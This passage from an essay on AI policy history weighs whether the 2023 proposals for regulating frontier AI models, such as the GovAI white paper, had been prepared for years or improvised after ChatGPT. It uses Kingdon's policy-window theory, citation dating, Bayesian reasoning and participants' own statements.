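| Safety standards | White House and Seoul promises, EU code, SB 53, RAISE | The EU has a detailed code; American companies mostly write their own frameworks; the SAFE AI Act would set federal standards |
| Reporting to government | Biden's order, EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE | Compulsory in the EU and California, and in New York from January; the federal duty ended in 2025 |
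| Outside scrutiny | White House promises, SB 1047, EU code | Part of the EU code, with exceptions; dropped from SB 53; White House deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047, SB 53, EU code | Law in California; in the June federal draft but not the July FRONTIER Act |
| Licensing | MONITOR Act | No licensing law; the federal government clears some releases informally |
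| Compute threshold | Biden's order, SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE and FRONTIER ($10^{26}$), EU AI Act ($10^{25}$) | In force in the EU and California; American texts often add revenue or spending |

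## Prepared or improvised: weighing the evidence

Some of the 2023 proposals are now law in Europe and California, and others are before Congress. It is easier to establish whether the proposals had been prepared over years or put together in a few months than how much influence they had, because drafts, versions and references have dates.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they must deal with. In the policy stream, specialists in universities, think tanks and government offices develop solutions, often for years before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of elections,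 the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When a crisis or a political change suddenly makes officials want a solution, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Officials seldom have time to invent something new, so advocates with a proposal ready have a large advantage.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened such a window. The preparation hypothesis is that members of the network had already worked out the main proposals in enough detail by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 that they mostly just had to write them up. The improvisation hypothesis is that they made most of the important choices after that date, in response to the new demand, even if they drew on older ideas.

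If the authors were prepared, their earlier publications should contain the proposals in recognisable detail, and drafts should have existed before officials asked for them. Later versions should differ little from the first, and groups without the same history should have been slower or vaguer. If the authors improvised, their earlier publications should contain only general ideas, and much of the supporting material should date from spring 2023. The text should also have gaps, and newcomers should have been about as fast.

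Kingdon's theory doesn't require finished proposals. He thought advocates mostly recombine familiar ideas, so a paper assembled in ten weeks from ideas several years old would fit his account very well. It would also partly fit both hypotheses.

A piece of evidence helps to decide between them only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\frac{P(\text{prepared} \mid E)}{P(\text{improvised} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{prepared})}{P(\text{improvised})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{prepared})}{P(E \mid \text{improvised})}$$

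where $E$ is the evidence. If the last fraction is close to 1, the evidence hardly changes the odds. Several of the facts that people cite about the 2023 papers, including their speed, turn out to be of this kind.

### How old the parts were

The white paper is the best of the three papers to examine part by part because it has the most parts. The table lists the earliest public statement of each part by members of the network, as far as the published record shows.

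| Part of the white paper | Earliest statement | What 2023 added |
|--|--|--|
| Risk assessment | 2018, for sensitive research before publication | Tests for named dangerous capabilities and for how controllable a model is |
| Outside scrutiny | 2018 for red teaming, 2020 for audits | Conditions that auditors need, such as access and time |
| Release according to risk | 2019, with the staged release of GPT-2 | Four levels of risk with different conditions |
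| Monitoring after release | 2020, as sharing of information about incidents | A new assessment about every three months |
| Visibility for regulators | 2018 for whistleblowers, 2021 for government monitoring | Reporting duties for developers of frontier models |
| Compute threshold | April 2023, for export controls | An exemption for every model below it |
| Licensing of models | April 2023 | Separate licences to develop and to deploy |

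Anderljung and colleagues' references mostly fit this dating. They cite the 2020 report on verifiable claims for outside scrutiny and Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper for government audits. They cite no forerunner in the passage on the four levels of risk.

Release according to risk does have a partial precedent. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, while watching for misuse. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark helped write the company's report on that experiment, and in the same year Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya wrote about when researchers should publish tools for making synthetic media. The white paper cites both works. But releasing a model slowly and watching what happens is still very different from following a protocol that sets in advance which test results should lead to which restrictions.

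The parts also differ in how much work remained. In 2020 nobody had established techniques for auditing an AI system. Three years later, Anderljung and colleagues listed five conditions for good outside scrutiny: auditors need expertise, enough access to the model, and enough time and money; someone should publish their results or give them to a regulator; and they should be able to check an update quickly before the developer makes it. This advice is useful, but it concerns the auditors' working conditions. Anderljung and colleagues also listed eight qualities that future evaluations should have, such as being standardised, safe to perform and strongly indicative of real danger, but the technical question of how to carry out an audit was still open.

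The legal definition of a frontier model was also unfinished. Jonas Schuett had already worked out that a good legal definition of AI should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Anderljung and colleagues adopted his criteria but had no definition that met them. On how to identify planned models that might turn out to be dangerous, they wrote that they did "not have a definite recommendation" and listed several options. They also left open which agency should be in charge, how their rules would fit with other AI laws, and what governments should do internationally. If they had spent years on a licensing proposal, they would probably have had a view on at least which agency should run it.

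Licensing is the newest part and attracted the most attention. Anderljung and colleagues support it in a footnote with recent statements and polls. The earliest statement is from 19 April 2023, when Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a licensing regime was necessary. His colleague Jeff Alstott emailed his confidential licensing plan the same day, two days after Muehlhauser posted his list. Anderljung and colleagues also cite a Microsoft policy paper and the Senate hearing at which Sam Altman testified, both from May, and two opinion polls. They date one of the polls to January 2022 in their text and to 2023 in their references.

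The authors saved a lot of time by borrowing the general form of a licence from other industries. They still had to adapt it to AI, and their choice between licensing a model's development or its deployment has no published precedent in the network.

Much of the older material came from outside the network. Anderljung and colleagues describe risk assessment as part of a long tradition in AI ethics, and cite the standard forms that researchers such as Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru had designed for documenting models and datasets. Their discussion of audits cites four works by Deborah Raji, who later told Politico that the network was distracting lawmakers from present harms. So the age of an idea shows that somebody had prepared it, but not always that the network had.

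This kind of tracing has two weaknesses. First, how old a proposal looks depends on how broadly it is described. "Test AI before releasing it" goes back at least to 2018, while "reassess every three months" doesn't. Broad descriptions therefore make the network look better prepared than it was. Second, much of the network's work before 2023 was private, which makes it look less prepared than it was. For example, some of the 443 policy ideas that Abi Olvera collected may have been about licensing models, in which case that idea would be older than the table shows.

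By November 2022, the authors probably had policy tools but no design for a regulatory system. Audits, red teaming, incident reports and government monitoring were old and detailed enough to fit the preparation hypothesis. The compute threshold, the four levels of risk and the licences, which turned a set of good practices into a proposal for regulation, fit improvisation better.

### How long the papers took

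Schuett and colleagues published their survey results 15 days after sending the survey out, so they can't have done all the work in that time. The statements, the list of experts and the analysis plan were ready before the first invitation went out, and much of the paper's text was probably ready before the last answer arrived. But the preparation needn't have taken years. Their sources for the statements included a plan to commission outside audits that OpenAI announced in February 2023, so they were still working on the questionnaire no more than about two months before sending it out.

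A survey is also unusual in that its authors don't need to have answers. GovAI could ask whether companies should commission audits without knowing how an audit would work. The survey's speed is therefore good evidence that GovAI had contacts and research skills, but weak evidence that it had policies ready.

The white paper took longer. Its contribution notes mention a workshop on a draft, and its 24 authors thank 35 other people for feedback. If they circulated the draft two weeks before the workshop and needed a month afterwards to revise it, they had a draft by the last week of May and had probably started work before Altman testified on May 16.

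Anderljung and colleagues cite at least two dozen research papers and technical reports that first appeared between mid-March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and mid-June. They also cite official documents from each month of that spring, and their latest reference with an exact date is from 8 June, four weeks before publication.

Authors often add a few recent citations to an old draft, so the number alone proves little. How the argument uses them matters more. Some are incidental, such as a paper on running image generators on phones, but others are important. The treatment of dangerous capabilities relies on the May evaluation paper, the appendix on emergent abilities responds to a paper from the end of April, and the footnote on licensing depends almost entirely on sources from April and May. Three footnotes also cite nine percentages from GovAI's new survey as evidence that experts supported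 the standards. In 2022, someone could have written a paper on regulating large models, but it would have lacked much of what is in this one.

The large majority of the 286 references are older, but this doesn't show that the writing began earlier, because a person who starts writing in March 2023 will still cite work from 2018. The older references do show how much reading the 24 specialists could draw on, and each could contribute the literature they already knew. The reference list includes two works twice under different numbers, one by Raji on audits and one on trends in computing power, which is typical when several people write separate parts against a deadline.

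Those duplicates remain in the fourth version, dated 7 November 2023, four months after the first. Anderljung and colleagues don't mention the White House commitments, Biden's order or the Bletchley Declaration, all of which came between the two versions. The proposals, the licensing text and the suggested threshold are the same as in July, and the changes are corrections and copy-edits.

The stability of the text across versions barely affects the odds, because it is nearly as likely if the authors improvised as if they had prepared. People who have thought about a subject for years should have less to take back. But researchers rarely rewrite a policy paper once it is out, and any real change would have needed the agreement of 24 people, several of whom had new work by then. The uncorrected reference list also indicates that nobody went through the paper thoroughly in those four months.

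The evaluation paper has the strongest evidence of an early start, because its authors held an online session on the subject in February 2023. That was still more than two months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. None of the three papers has a known draft from before the release. The only known draft that old is of the paper on international institutions by Ho and colleagues.

### What the participants said

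Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in the annual report that the present moment was in many ways one "for which we have been preparing for years". GovAI repeated the line in its website summary.

He had good reasons to write this whether or not it was true, since GovAI wanted new donors and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. Suppose a director would write such a sentence with a probability of 90% if the organisation had prepared and 70% if it hadn't. The ratio is about 1.3, which would move someone who started at even odds to

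$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.7} \approx 56\%$$

The numbers are only illustrative, but no plausible ones would make the sentence strong evidence.

Garfinkel's description of the preparation is more informative. He wrote that GovAI's team had bet nearly a decade earlier on the importance of AI, and of general-purpose AI in particular. He also pointed to its research and advice, and to its work training people and finding them jobs. He didn't write that GovAI had policies ready. His remark that concrete proposals were in short supply came after all three papers were out, although it too was useful to GovAI, which was asking for money to produce more of them.

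The details in the report support the claim that the preparation consisted of training people. GovAI took 24 researchers into its three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and in early 2023 it ran an eight-week course on AI for current and future American policy staff. Its best example is Lennart Heim, who arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was a leading figure in the field. People who already knew a subject could write a paper in the ten weeks after GPT-4, but nobody could have trained Heim in that time.

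GovAI also describes the white paper as "among the earliest and most thorough treatments" of the case for regulating frontier AI. That is probably accurate, but it fits badly with the stronger form of the preparation hypothesis. If people at GovAI had worked out the case years before, it is odd that one of the earliest treatments appeared only in July 2023.

Markus Anderljung addressed the same question that July in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on risks from AI. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had been under the impression for some time that the field had no clear, "shovel-ready" policy agenda, meaning one that governments could start on at once, and she asked how true this still was. "Much less so than it was in the past," he replied, adding that there was now a list of useful things to do.

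Rodriguez suggested that this was because of field-building, the effort to create a group of people whose job is to work out what the policy should be. Anderljung agreed that it was one reason and gave two more. First, the problem had become clearer. If the most capable systems need enormous amounts of computing power, then a handful of companies will build them, using methods that outsiders roughly understand, and a regulator knows where to look. Second, governments and companies had begun to act, so researchers could take something that a government already planned and ask, "What's a good version of X?" rather than search through everything that anyone might do about AI.

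Both speakers had an interest in finding that field-building had worked. Anderljung was promoting a new paper, and 80,000 Hours had spent years advising people to go into AI governance. GovAI and 80,000 Hours also shared a legal sponsor at the time, Effective Ventures. Anderljung's agreement with Rodriguez's suggestion is therefore weaker evidence than the reasons he added himself, which did not flatter GovAI.

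The first of those two reasons is some evidence of preparation, because researchers had known since 2020 that larger training runs produced better models, and the network could have used the period before ChatGPT to think through the implications. Anderljung said more cautiously that the problem had become clearer, or at least that people had started to realise it was clearer. The second reason is evidence of improvisation almost by definition, because researchers can't improve a government's plan until the government has one.

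He also said that the previous six months had gone better for policy than he had expected, mainly because of ChatGPT. As head of GovAI's policy team, he had the most reason of anyone in the network to expect a policy window in early 2023. Muehlhauser had guessed in 2021 that the decisive period would most likely begin in 2025 or later. They had prepared for a window but had not expected one as early as 2023.

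By saying "less so than in the past", Anderljung also implied that the agenda had been missing, as Muehlhauser found in 2021 and the survey on intermediate goals partly confirmed at the end of 2022. Three people with a motive to describe the field as ready, including the head of AI governance grants at its largest funder, described it at some point as short of proposals. Statements against the speaker's interest are the most reliable part of this testimony, and they mostly agree.

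### Other groups that were fast

Several others produced detailed proposals that spring as quickly as the network did, so the network's long preparation is not the obvious explanation for its speed.

The Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* on 12 April 2023, three weeks after its open letter. It made seven recommendations: outside audits and certification, regulation of access to large amounts of computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, more money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. The first three cover much of what the white paper proposed almost three months later. Microsoft's policy paper, which supported licences, came out in May.

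The critics were fast too. Narayanan and Kapoor published their case against licensing 25 days after Altman's testimony, while the white paper appeared 51 days after it. Howard's essay followed the white paper by four days, but he had been reading a draft, so he had more than four days to work on it.

These comparisons weaken the argument from speed, but none is a clean test, because almost everyone who published something substantial in the spring and summer of 2023 had already been working on AI policy, inside the network or outside it. The Future of Life Institute had existed since 2014, had been working on the EU's AI Act for about two years, and had helped to fund GovAI. Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing critically about AI since well before ChatGPT. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was an existing group under a new name.

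The tasks also differed in difficulty. A critic can object to licensing without designing a detailed alternative, and a list of recommendations is easier to write than the reasoning behind it. *Policymaking in the Pause* called for agencies and audits, but it had nothing like the white paper's discussion of when a licence to deploy would come too late, or its four levels of risk. The network was unusual in producing so many detailed papers on connected subjects in about six months, covering testing, licensing, open release, cloud computing and international bodies. An expert with strong views and a free fortnight can write a single article of a few thousand words, but a series like that needs dozens of people who already know the literature and one another.

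The two lists also overlap. The Future of Life Institute and GovAI could both propose audits, control of computing power and new agencies within the same few months because these ideas had been circulating among the same few hundred people for years. Kingdon compared the policy stream to a primeval soup, in which ideas float about, bump into one another and combine. The comparison fits the field in early 2023 rather well, since nobody owned the ideas and anyone who had been in the field long enough could use them.

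### What the company authors brought

A third explanation is that the papers came quickly because people at the companies contributed knowledge and access that outsiders lacked. They knew how developers plan and train large models, could see test results before the public did, and could get colleagues and officials to read a draft. On this view, how long GovAI had been preparing matters less, because it could get the necessary knowledge from people in San Francisco and London offices.

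It is clearly right about the evaluation paper, most of whose authors worked at AI companies. A group without company employees could have argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, but would have known much less about how to fit the tests into a training run.

The evidence on the white paper is mixed. Without Leung and O'Keefe of OpenAI, the paper would have needed other main authors or more time. It also contains some practical knowledge of AI development. For instance, Anderljung and colleagues note that companies commonly save copies of a model partway through training, which would allow tests at that stage. They also note that companies plan the amount of computation carefully in advance, which makes a compute threshold workable. But an outsider could have learned most of this from public sources. On how leading developers use external testers, the paper cites documents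 that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published.

Other specialists were as useful as the company staff. Two authors, Kevin Wolf and Alan Hayes, worked at the law firm Akin Gump, and the footnotes on enforcement cite specific provisions of American and European financial, environmental and public health law. Economists, academic lawyers and a former British government secondee covered other parts. The paper is vaguest on political questions, such as which agency should hold the power and how to keep a government from abusing it, where company knowledge helped little.

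The network could write quickly without company co-authors, which suggests they were not the main reason for the speed. The survey had none and was the fastest paper, though 25 of its respondents worked at companies. GovAI's paper on open release also had none, and it appeared in September, while the subject was still new to most governments. Company co-authors did make some of the papers better informed.

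The explanation also overlaps with preparation, because all three company employees among the white paper's lead authors had earlier ties to GovAI. In 2021 Muehlhauser had advised people to earn credibility in companies and governments for later use. By 2023 some people who had taken that path, whether or not they had his advice in mind, could write about frontier models from the inside, with colleagues they had known for years. This was a kind of preparation, but it didn't include a draft of the licensing scheme.
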